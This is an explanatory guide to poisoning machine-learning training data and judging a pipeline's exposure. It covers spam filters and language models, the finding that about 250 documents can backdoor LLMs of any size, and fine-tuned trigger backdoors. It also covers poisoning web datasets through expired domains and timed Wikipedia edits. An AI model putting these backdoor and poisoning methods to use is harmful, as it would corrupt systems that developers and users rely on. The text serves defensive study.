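# Why machine-learning models are easy to poison, and how to judge and protect a training pipeline

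## What poisoning is and where a training pipeline lets it in

Poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes a machine-learning system's training data, or tampers with the model directly, so that the finished system misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known example to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models, mostly in the laboratory. In a few cases, outsiders have poisoned products in public use.

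### How a model learns

A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. To build a spam filter, a company might collect 10,000 old emails and label each one "spam" or "legitimate". The model starts as a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the emails through the formula, computes a penalty (the loss) for outputs that don't match the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. The company then tests the filter on labelled emails it held back from training. The filter's accuracy is the fraction of these it classifies correctly.

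Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through several rounds of this. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from all over the internet. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers, so whoever wrote the text also wrote the answers. No team could read all of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. After pretraining comes fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller dataset for a particular use. For a chatbot, this typically means training on sample answers that people have written, then on human judgements about which of several answers is better.

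Few organisations pay to pretrain their own models. A hospital with two thousand labelled X-rays can take an image model that someone else trained on millions of everyday photographs and continue training it on the X-rays. This reuse is called transfer learning, and the borrowed model is called the base model. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on poisoning, Cinà attributes the practice to the cost of hardware and labelled data. He calls it the Achilles' heel of machine-learning development, since the borrower did not see what was done to the borrowed data or model beforehand.

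### Three things an attacker may want

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker placed or altered. The poison count is the number of poisoned samples in a training set, and the poison share is the fraction of the set they make up. How large either must be for an attack to succeed depends a good deal on the attacker's goal.

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, so that people stop using it. In 2008 Nelson and co-workers demonstrated this on a spam filter by putting long runs of words from ordinary correspondence into emails that the filter would be trained on as spam. The filter then began to block legitimate mail. Researchers call these untargeted, indiscriminate or availability attacks. The crude version, in which the attacker only supplies wrong labels, may require poisoning a large share of the training data. It is also the easiest kind to notice,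 because the damage appears in the standard performance figures most teams track, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

Targeted poisoning makes a model wrong about one subject without affecting its other predictions. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own security reviews, gives the example of someone who submits a genuine antivirus product to a malware-detection service as malware. If the service learns to classify it that way, its customers' machines start removing their own protection. Overall accuracy barely changes, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes these attacks as harder to detect. The subject can also be a group of cases, such as all records that share certain features. The number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the group,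 so a narrow subject takes fewer.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker may alter at most a fraction α of the training set, typically around 1%. A model trained on the altered set must respond to the trigger as the attacker intends, and must perform about as well on inputs without the trigger as it would have without the attack. In the paper's example, the attacker pastes a small red square onto some training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model still recognises a horse in an ordinary photograph, but labels the same photograph "dog" when the red square is added.

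Those two conditions are measured separately. Clean accuracy is how well the model does on ordinary test inputs, and attack success rate is the share of trials in which the planted behaviour appears when it is meant to. A developer can measure clean accuracy at any time, but measuring attack success rate requires knowing or finding the trigger. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. This is logically correct, but it is more useful for a defender to distinguish them, because a tester who asks about the right subject will catch a targeted attack but can miss a backdoor even after asking about every subject without using the trigger.

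In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, for instance by changing a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model itself, and the fault stays in every copy until someone removes it.

### Who can reach each stage

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, divides the life of a model into ten stages. It marks poisoning as a likely threat at all of them except testing and evaluation, from data collection to the monitoring of a model in use. To protect a pipeline, it helps to know who outside the organisation can change what the model learns at each stage.

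At **collection**, the attacker may be anyone who can publish or edit a web page the developer copies, any user whose messages the developer keeps, or any supplier of a dataset. Microsoft observed in a summary of its early findings that attackers don't need to compromise a dataset they are free to contribute to. Break-ins are also a risk, and they can happen outside the developer's own systems. Marshall and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on oil-futures prices from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who compromises the website can then decide what the company's model learns without breaking into the company itself.

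During **cleaning**, developers remove duplicates and broken records and convert the rest to a common format. The outsiders at this stage are contractors with permission to edit the data and the suppliers of the software that selects which records to keep.

**Labelling** often goes to paid annotators, volunteers on a public platform, or another program. Trustworthy labels help, but an attacker can still poison the data without controlling them. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, but the label comes from antivirus signatures that the submitter cannot control. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that work under this restriction clean-label poisoning. Every label is what an honest labeller would have given, and the attacker does harm by choosing or altering the examples.

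The **choice of a base model** exposes the developer to everyone who could influence that model earlier, including the people who trained it, those who wrote the data they used, and anyone who could replace the file on its way to the developer. Later fine-tuning on good data does not reliably remove an existing backdoor.

**Training** runs on other people's software and often on other people's computers. A cloud provider that carries out the training, or an intruder at that provider, could alter the model's structure. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that manipulates the random numbers used in a routine training step, making the model worse at recognising selected classes without changing any data or labels. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, so each participant can send a malicious update.

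**Testing** does not alter the model, which is presumably why ENISA leaves those two boxes empty. An outsider can still affect the test results, because developers commonly split one collection into a training part and a test part. If the collection contains poisoned samples, so will the test part. The test then counts a wrong answer as correct if it matches a wrong label. ENISA advises removing suspicious samples from both parts.

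Once the model is in use, members of the public can send it inputs, one of which may carry a trigger. A backdoor attack needs this access as well as earlier access to the data or the model. Anyone with write access to the stored model can also replace it with another.

**Retraining** lets users supply training data, and the best-documented real cases of poisoning happened at this stage. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it from its conversations. Within 24 hours users had taught it to be offensive, and the company withdrew it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious messages would pass. On VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware so that the service would misclassify it. In each case the attackers acted after release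 and relied on the next update to learn from their data. The public already had some control over how these three products were trained. The need for such control is why Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world.

### Why the algorithm cannot settle the matter

All these routes work because the training procedure described above lowers a penalty averaged over examples and their labels, without recording who supplied each example or why. A thousand samples from one attacker affect the parameters in the same way as a thousand samples from a thousand honest strangers. Marshall and colleagues say the oil-futures model "has no notion that the data is tainted".

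There is a limit to how well any algorithm can work out from the data alone which samples to distrust, a problem theorists have studied since the 1980s. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 emails in the earlier example are copies of one newsletter, and an attacker can change 100 labels, a poison share of 1%. The attacker relabels 100 copies as legitimate if the newsletter is spam, or as spam if it is legitimate. Either way, the developer receives the same training set, with 100 copies labelled each way, and no amount of computation can determine from it whether the newsletter is spam. A filter that gives every copy the same label will therefore misclassify 2% of all mail in one of the two cases.

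In general, if an attacker can corrupt a fraction η of the data, no learner that gives fixed answers can guarantee an error below 2η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how far a model can improve on this by answering with probabilities, such as by tossing a coin over the newsletter in the example. The best guaranteed error falls to η when the attacker can change only labels, and to 1.5η when the attacker can rewrite whole samples. In the second case, it falls further to η if the developer also has unlabelled examples that the attacker could not touch. This last improvement depends on the developer knowing where the data came from, which no analysis of the suspect data could reveal.

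The limits apply to average error over ordinary inputs, and a poison share of a tenth of a percent permits only a tiny average error. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, an early study by Kearns and Li, offers some hope on this basis that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if the rate of bad examples is kept low. But the theorems don't rule out an attacker concentrating all the poisoned examples on a single subject. Inputs with a trigger are so rare among ordinary ones that a backdoor can work every time and add almost nothing to the average error.

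Backdoors can also be hard to tell from ordinary patterns in the data, because a trigger is a feature that goes with a label, and untampered data contains many of those. Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, yet a model trained on them leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Similarly, a model trained on the original, unaltered collection tends to answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every method of detecting backdoors has to assume something about the data or the attack, and can fail when that assumption is wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide which sources to trust before training starts, using information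 that is not in the samples.

### ENISA's list, as questions for a pipeline

In the same 2021 report, ENISA linked eleven vulnerabilities to poisoning and a twelfth to altered labels, a special case of poisoning. Some are described tersely, but ENISA paired each with at least one protective measure, which makes the meaning fairly clear.

| ENISA's wording | What it means in practice | What to ask |
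|---|---|---|
| Model easy to poison | A few bad samples can move the model a long way, or the design has well-known weaknesses | How far would the outputs shift if one source turned out to be bad? |
| Lack of data for increasing robustness to poisoning | The set is so small that each sample carries great weight | How many independent samples support each thing the model must get right? |
| Poor access rights management | People hold permissions their work does not require | Who can change the data, the code and the model, and why? |
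| Poor data management | Nobody classifies the data or protects its integrity from arrival to deletion | Would anyone notice if a stored file changed? |
| Undefined indicators of proper functioning | Nobody has fixed measurements that would reveal a compromised model | Which figures should stay within which range, and who watches them? |
| Lack of consideration of attacks | Staff have never learned that poisoning exists | Have the data scientists and the security team discussed it together? |
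| Use of uncontrolled data | Data enters without checks on source, format or content | What has to happen before a new sample reaches training? |
| Use of unsafe data or models (for example in transfer learning) | The team builds on public data or a base model of unknown origin | Who made it, and what grounds are there to trust them? |
| Lack of control for poisoning | The finished model goes into service without a test for poisoning | What test does the model itself have to pass, and how often? |
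| No detection of poisoned samples in the training dataset | Nobody searches the set for suspicious samples | What screening takes place, and which attacks would it miss? |
| Weak access protection for model components | Permissions exist on paper, but passwords or logins are easy to get past | Could an outsider with one stolen password replace the model? |
| Use of unreliable sources to label data | Labels come from people or programs nobody has vetted | Who assigned the labels, and who checks a portion of them? |

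The rows overlap, and ENISA does not rank them. Several cover ordinary computer security, which a competent IT department may already handle, but those on screening, testing the model and indicators usually need someone who knows machine learning. ENISA acknowledges that researchers have not thoroughly validated the measures specific to machine learning, so a "yes" in every row is weaker evidence of safety than it would be in an established security audit.

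Where training data is scarce, ENISA recommends enlarging the training set to dilute any poison it contains, but this measure needs particular care. ENISA notes that it helps more against attacks on general performance than against backdoors, and that the extra data must come from reliable sources. Later research supports the caution about backdoors, since about 250 documents per model were enough to plant them in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text.

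## Estimating how much poison an attacker needs

A risk assessment has to begin with how many poisoned samples an attack needs, because that number determines which outsiders are a threat. Someone who can slip a few hundred documents into a training set is a threat if a few hundred are enough, but only a nuisance if the attack takes a hundred thousand. Adding clean samples makes an attack harder if its success depends on the poisoned share of the training set, but gives no protection if success depends on the number of poisoned samples. Both kinds of attack exist, and a spam filter simple enough to work out by hand shows why.

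### A spam filter worked by hand

Suppose a company has 10,000 spam mails and 10,000 legitimate ones. Its filter looks at each word separately and estimates how often the word appears in each class:

estimated frequency = (count + 1) / (N + 2)

Here N is the number of mails in the class, and the count is the number of those mails that contain the word. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate for an unseen word above zero. To judge a new mail, the filter divides each word's frequency in legitimate mail by its frequency in spam and multiplies the odds that the mail is legitimate by the result. A word that appears in no training mail has an estimated frequency of 1/10,002 in both classes, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

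Now suppose an attacker gets 20 mails into the training set, all marked legitimate and all containing an invented word. The word's estimated frequency rises to 21/10,022 in legitimate mail and stays at 1/10,002 in spam. The ratio is 20.96, so the word now multiplies the odds that a mail is legitimate by about 21. Adding it to a mail that the filter would have rated ten to one for spam changes the rating to about two to one for legitimate.

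With a million mails in each class, both frequencies are about a hundred times smaller, but dividing them still gives 21. The attack is just as strong, even though the poison share has fallen from 0.1% to 0.001%. The number of poisoned mails needed depends instead on the evidence the attacker has to overcome. If the odds are a hundred to one that a mail is spam, the attacker needs about 100 poisoned mails, however many clean ones the company holds.

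An ordinary word is harder to poison than an invented one because clean mails already contain it. If "prize" appears in 1,000 of the spam mails and 100 of the legitimate ones, it multiplies the odds of spam by 9.9. Adding 20 poisoned mails marked legitimate lowers that factor to 8.3. In a collection a hundred times larger with the same proportions, the same 20 mails would leave the factor at 10.0, because 10,000 legitimate mails already contain the word. More clean data doesn't dilute the poisoning of a rare trigger such as the invented word, because the added mails don't contain it.

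If the trigger word also appears in one of every 10,000 clean mails in each class, the 20 poisoned mails multiply the odds by 11 in the small collection and by only 1.2 in the large one. Extra clean data therefore helps against a trigger that occurs naturally, but the attacker can choose one that doesn't.

Clean accuracy would not give the attack away, since no ordinary mail contains the invented word.

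Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) formalize the intuition about rare triggers in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They prove that a single poisoned sample can be enough for linear models, which add up a weight for each feature much as the filter does, and for a simple type of neural network. The attacker doesn't have to see the clean data but does need general facts about it, such as the size of the training set and the range of the inputs. In the proof for linear classifiers, if clean samples overlap with the poisoned one, it has to be more extreme as the clean set grows, and more so the greater the overlap. If the clean data do not vary in the poisoned sample's direction, as with a word that no clean mail contains, the poisoned linear model gives the same answers on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. Peinemann and colleagues did not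 study whether a defender could spot the sample, and an extreme one may well be easy to find.

### 250 documents at every size

Until recently, most researchers who poisoned a language model's pretraining data made the poison a fixed share of that data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poисoned samples matters instead. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

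They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget, so the larger models also trained on more clean data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and trained every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

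The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a visible breakdown. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next token, so it is low for sensible prose and very high for random text.

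The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. In each run, the backdoor took hold after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. The runs with half and double the data are important because model size and data grow together in the others, so their effects could have cancelled out.

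The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number an attacker would need if success required a fixed 0.1% of the training tokens, a share used in earlier experiments.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents in a fixed 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
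| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An assessor who assumed that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data would overestimate the poison needed for the largest model by a factor of more than 600, and the error would grow with model size. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, calls the percentage measure unrealistic because it leads to experiments with volumes of poison that would probably never exist.

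Souly and colleagues then checked the result on a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and varied the share of poisoned samples between 0.1% and 5%. Attack success rates were similar across runs once they had included the same number of poisoned samples. The attack needed slightly more poisoned samples when many of them landed in the same batch (the group of samples behind one adjustment of the parameters). The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, so crowding the poison into a few batches wastes some of it.

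### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are thousands of times smaller than pretraining sets, so a few hundred samples can be a large share of the data. Souly and colleagues therefore varied the amount of clean data separately from the number of poisoned samples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many had to be poisoned. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly different.

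The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, it always took between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for the attack success rate to pass 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The paper's title uses the word "near-constant" because the number of poisoned samples needed grows slightly with the size of the training set. Souly and colleagues searched for simple formulas that fit their fine-tuning results, and in these the number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the set's size. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number needed by only three to five. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so these describe the measured range but are a poor basis for extrapolating beyond it.

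Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) independently replicated this finding the following year in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a model 161 times to take a hidden action on a trigger, and again the number of poisoned samples decided whether the backdoor took hold. It never did with fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the set. This supports the rule but casts doubt on any fixed threshold, because this one was several times higher than in the GPT-3.5 experiments, which tested a different behaviour on a different model.

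### What the number leaves out

The pretraining experiments planted simple behaviours, producing gibberish or switching languages, which are easy to learn from a few hundred examples. Anthropic describes these backdoors as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as carrying out a harmful action only in one setting, would take more poison.

The study's largest model was also far smaller than the largest in use. Vassilev and colleagues cite a model with 520 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the biggest training set in the study. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about four millionths of a percent of the text, but an experiment that stopped at 260 billion tokens cannot show whether they would be enough. The study also did not establish whether such a backdoor would survive the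 further training that turns a pretrained model into a product.

The limited evidence on model size gives little reason to think that larger models are harder to poison. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily than smaller ones. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model with 72 billion parameters picked up hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Souly and colleagues suggest that the larger models in their own experiments may have learned faster from each poisoned document but been slowed slightly by the additional clean data. If so, increasing model size faster than the amount of training data would make models easier to poison.

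The figure of 250 understates the attacker's work in one respect, because it counts only documents that reach the training set, and most text posted on the web never does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of attempts to place text through web comments would end up in a typical corpus. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which it considers feasible with automated commenting. A defender can therefore make an attack considerably harder at the point of collection, even though the same number of documents must get through.

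### Damage to the whole model depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything can't rely on a rare trigger. The poison has to compete with clean data on ordinary inputs, as with "prize", so the poisoned share of the training data does matter here.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this in language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed poisoned text into the pretraining data at various shares, using gibberish in some runs and unprompted switches into French in others. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one of the same design on the same schedule, and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, followed a power law in the poison share ε:

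Δ ≈ C · ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. This is surprising because a smooth model should give an exponent of exactly 2.

A model with a single parameter θ is enough to see why. Let the clean loss be lowest at θ = 0. Close to its lowest point, almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola, so the clean loss is about ½hθ², where h measures how sharply the curve bends. The poisoned samples have a different loss, which slopes at that point with steepness g and so pulls the parameter to one side. Training minimises a mixture of the two:

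(1 − ε) · ½hθ² + ε · gθ

For a small poison share, the minimum lies at about θ = −εg/h, so the parameter moves in proportion to the share. Substituting this into the clean loss gives an increase of ε²g²/2h, so doubling the share quadruples the damage. The damage is small at first because the clean loss curve is flat at its minimum, where a small displacement raises the loss very little. Halder and colleagues prove the general version for any number of parameters, provided the loss curves are smooth enough and the clean model sits at a true minimum.

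Under a square law, small shares of poison would do almost no harm. Measured exponents that are not whole numbers mean that one of the law's assumptions fails, and Halder and colleagues propose that this happens because language contains many rare things, each with few examples. They demonstrate this in a simplified model that they can solve exactly. When clean data is ample, each item's small portion of poison is mixed with many clean samples, so the error on each item is proportional to ε and the loss to ε². When each item has only a handful of clean examples, a single poisoned sample can outweigh them. A poisoned share of ε then leaves most items untouched but makes the model badly wrong on a number of items proportional to ε, so the damage is also proportional to ε.

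The simplified model also caps the influence of extreme examples, and the best cap depends on the poison share, which lowers both exponents. In one case Halder and colleagues worked out, the exponent is 1 with ample data and ½ with scarce data. With an exponent of ½, cutting the poison share to a hundredth of its original value only cuts the damage to a tenth. They say they have not proved the assumptions that connect the simplified model to real language models. They also used larger poison shares than backdoor experiments do, so the law may not hold for the tiny shares in the table above. It is safer for a defender to assume that dilution reduces general damage without relying on the square law to calculate by how much.

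The square law also appears in theoretical work on why backdoors are hard to see. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solve a small classifier exactly and find that a backdoor changes its clean accuracy only in proportion to the square of the poison share. At a share of 0.1%, the square is one in a million. They also calculate that an attacker who cuts the share by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's internal features stay fixed during training. If the model learns its features from the data, as modern networks do, the trigger only needs to be about three times as strong, because training creates a feature that detects it. This only partly explains the experiments on language models, because the share still has some influence in the theory but had almost none in the experiments.

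### Whether more clean data helps

Later evidence supports both ENISA's 2021 advice to enlarge the training set and its warning that this helps less against backdoors. If an attacker can contribute a fixed number of samples and wants to degrade the model generally, doubling the clean data halves the poisoned share and reduces the damage. Doubling the data does almost nothing against a backdoor with a rare trigger, and it can make the attack easier if the new data comes from sources that anyone can write to. Souly and colleagues point out that as a training set grows, attackers have more places to insert poison, while the number of samples they need hardly changes.

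More recent experiments suggest that clean data can itself strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on requests to name a bird. Each of the 600 poisoned samples paired a request containing the name Michael with a bird name that went out of use after the 19th century. Earlier work had found that such answers can make a model write as though it were living in that century. After training on the poisoned samples alone, the model did this in about 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean samples, with other people's names and bird names still in use, raised the figure to 72%. For other names it remained low.

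The explanation they offer is that the poisoned samples alone are ambiguous. Each contains both a request for a bird and the name Michael, so a model can't tell which of the two goes with the old-fashioned style. Clean samples with the same request and an ordinary answer settle the question in favour of the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

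L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c), and the link to the trigger is harder to form. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned samples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean samples of the same kind raises it to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned samples, the strength would be 0.06, so under this formula an attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned samples.

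These figures resemble those from one of their experiments, in which the poisoned samples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Training on 5,000 such lists produced no German. After 100,000 ordinary lists were added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger name was present. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. A small image classifier behaved similarly, so the cause is probably not peculiar to language models.

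Clean data that closely matched the poisoned samples had the strongest effect, while general instruction data had a weak effect or none. Clarke and colleagues also review earlier cases in which clean data weakened an attack, including one on human preference ratings that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Apart from the image classifier, their experiments cover only fine-tuning of two small models, and most poisoned datasets that worked in other studies didn't need clean data to do so. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with the common check of training a test model on a suspicious batch by itself. The backdoor may stay hidden in that test and appear only after the team adds the batch to its main data.

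### Why earlier tests found poisoning fragile

Not long ago there were good reasons to think that researchers had exaggerated the danger. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) noted that published attacks had been tested under different and often unrealistic conditions. They ran several of these attacks through the same tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that success depended heavily on details of the set-up.

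Bullseye Polytope, an attack on transfer learning, succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the victim's model and in 8.5% when the attacker did not. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models from scratch on poisoned pictures, the same attack succeeded about 2% of the time on average, and two related attacks did worse. The most successful attack in that test, Witches' Brew, worked in 45% of trials on one network design and 8% on another. From these results, a defender in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that an attacker without inside knowledge would usually fail.

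The newer experiments don't contradict the 2021 tests, because the attackers had an easier task. Most of the attacks in the 2021 tests had to hide in correctly labelled pictures, through small changes calculated using a particular model. When the victim used another model, those changes no longer suited it. In the language-model experiments, the attacker writes whole documents in which the trigger and the planted behaviour appear side by side. This takes no knowledge of the victim's model, and it worked on models trained from scratch at four sizes. But the poisoned documents look odd to anyone who reads them, so screening may catch them.

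The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs still depends partly on test conditions. In the GPT-3.5 experiments of Souly and colleagues, changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, shifted that number from 20 to 90. This mattered far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data. Published counts are therefore best treated as orders of magnitude: tens to perhaps a thousand samples for fine-tuning, and a few hundred documents for a simple behaviour planted in pretraining.

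Suppose a company fine-tunes a support chatbot on 50,000 past conversations, and one customer could have started 100 of them. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 90 samples were enough to plant a simple behaviour, so the company should assume that this customer could plant one too, even though 100 conversations are only 0.2% of the training set. Limiting each customer to ten conversations in the training set would put a single account below that range, but someone who opened ten accounts could still contribute 100.

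## Deciding which web data to let in

A company that trains on its own customers' conversations can limit how many each account contributes, but a developer that trains on the open web has no accounts to limit. Much of the text used to train large language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. The archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Page owners can change their pages at any time, and visitors can add text to many of them. The people who choose pages for training don't control these changes and read almost none of the pages.

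Many developers let others choose their web data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, and reports that its developers did no crawling of their own. They used established datasets from research institutes and other organisations, and relied on those providers to have excluded the work of copyright holders who had opted out.

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get samples into a training set and studied what would happen next. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an outsider could do it without a break-in, both of which depend on timing.

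### Links that change after someone has checked them

Publishers of large image datasets often release a list of captioned web addresses instead of the pictures themselves, because storing the pictures is expensive and redistributing them raises copyright and privacy problems. One such list, LAION-5B, covers five billion images, or several hundred terabytes. Anyone training on it must download the pictures, perhaps years after the publisher collected the links. Whoever controls an address at that point decides which picture it delivers, even though the list hasn't changed.

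Some of those addresses are for sale. A domain name lapses when its owner stops paying for it, and old links then lead to whatever the next buyer puts there. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

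Even a new dataset has this weakness. The publisher of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting its links, and some of the domains expired during that time. On the day of release, anyone could have bought control of 0.1% of the images for less than $1,000.

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domain. To find out whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

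A buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the pictures was enough to poison a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they chose ten target pictures and paired each with an unrelated object, such as an apple. For each target, they found 1,000 captions that mentioned its object (0.00025% of the dataset) and replaced the accompanying pictures with the target. The model they trained on this copy classified six of the ten targets as the wrong object. When they did the same with captions that LAION had flagged as unsafe, a widely used image-safety filter misclassified nine of ten harmless pictures. An attacker with $60 could control about forty times as many pictures as one of these attacks used, but the captions might not be suitable.

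Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had both changed owner and begun serving different images. In CC-3M, an older dataset for which they had the original images, one domain met both conditions, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but they could inspect only a few thousand of its domains. About 183 million of its images (45%) had changed measurably within nine months, so a changed image is very weak evidence of an attack.

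A publisher can prevent the switch by including a checksum with each link. A checksum, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The downloader recomputes the code and discards any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, six began offering checksums of the images. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

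These repairs are incomplete. LAION-400M's checksums are optional, and three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had none. Two older face datasets already came with checksums, but most download scripts for them didn't verify them. Checksums therefore protect a team only if the dataset includes them and the team's download software verifies them.

Maintainers have a practical reason for making the check optional. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Websites often resize and recompress their pictures, and a strict check rejects these altered copies along with any poison. Looser codes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a picture to pass them.

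The conference committee that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where people have neglected standard precautions. Carlini and colleagues replied that this describes every large dataset of the past decade. Both points are fair. Since standard precautions would stop the attack, this is one of the easier weaknesses to fix, provided the team can accept losing some data.

### Edits that a snapshot preserves

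Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site. It publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on that. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying process reaches an article during those minutes, the bad text stays in that copy permanently.

The process that copies Wikipedia into a snapshot visits articles in a regular order. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could usually predict the time of a visit to within about half an hour. They combined this with 18 months of edit records to see how long bad edits last, and estimated that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. They made no edits themselves. Their estimate is cautious about timing but ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on suspicious accounts, so they don't expect anyone to reach 6.5%, though an attacker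 who wants to plant one behaviour needs far less.

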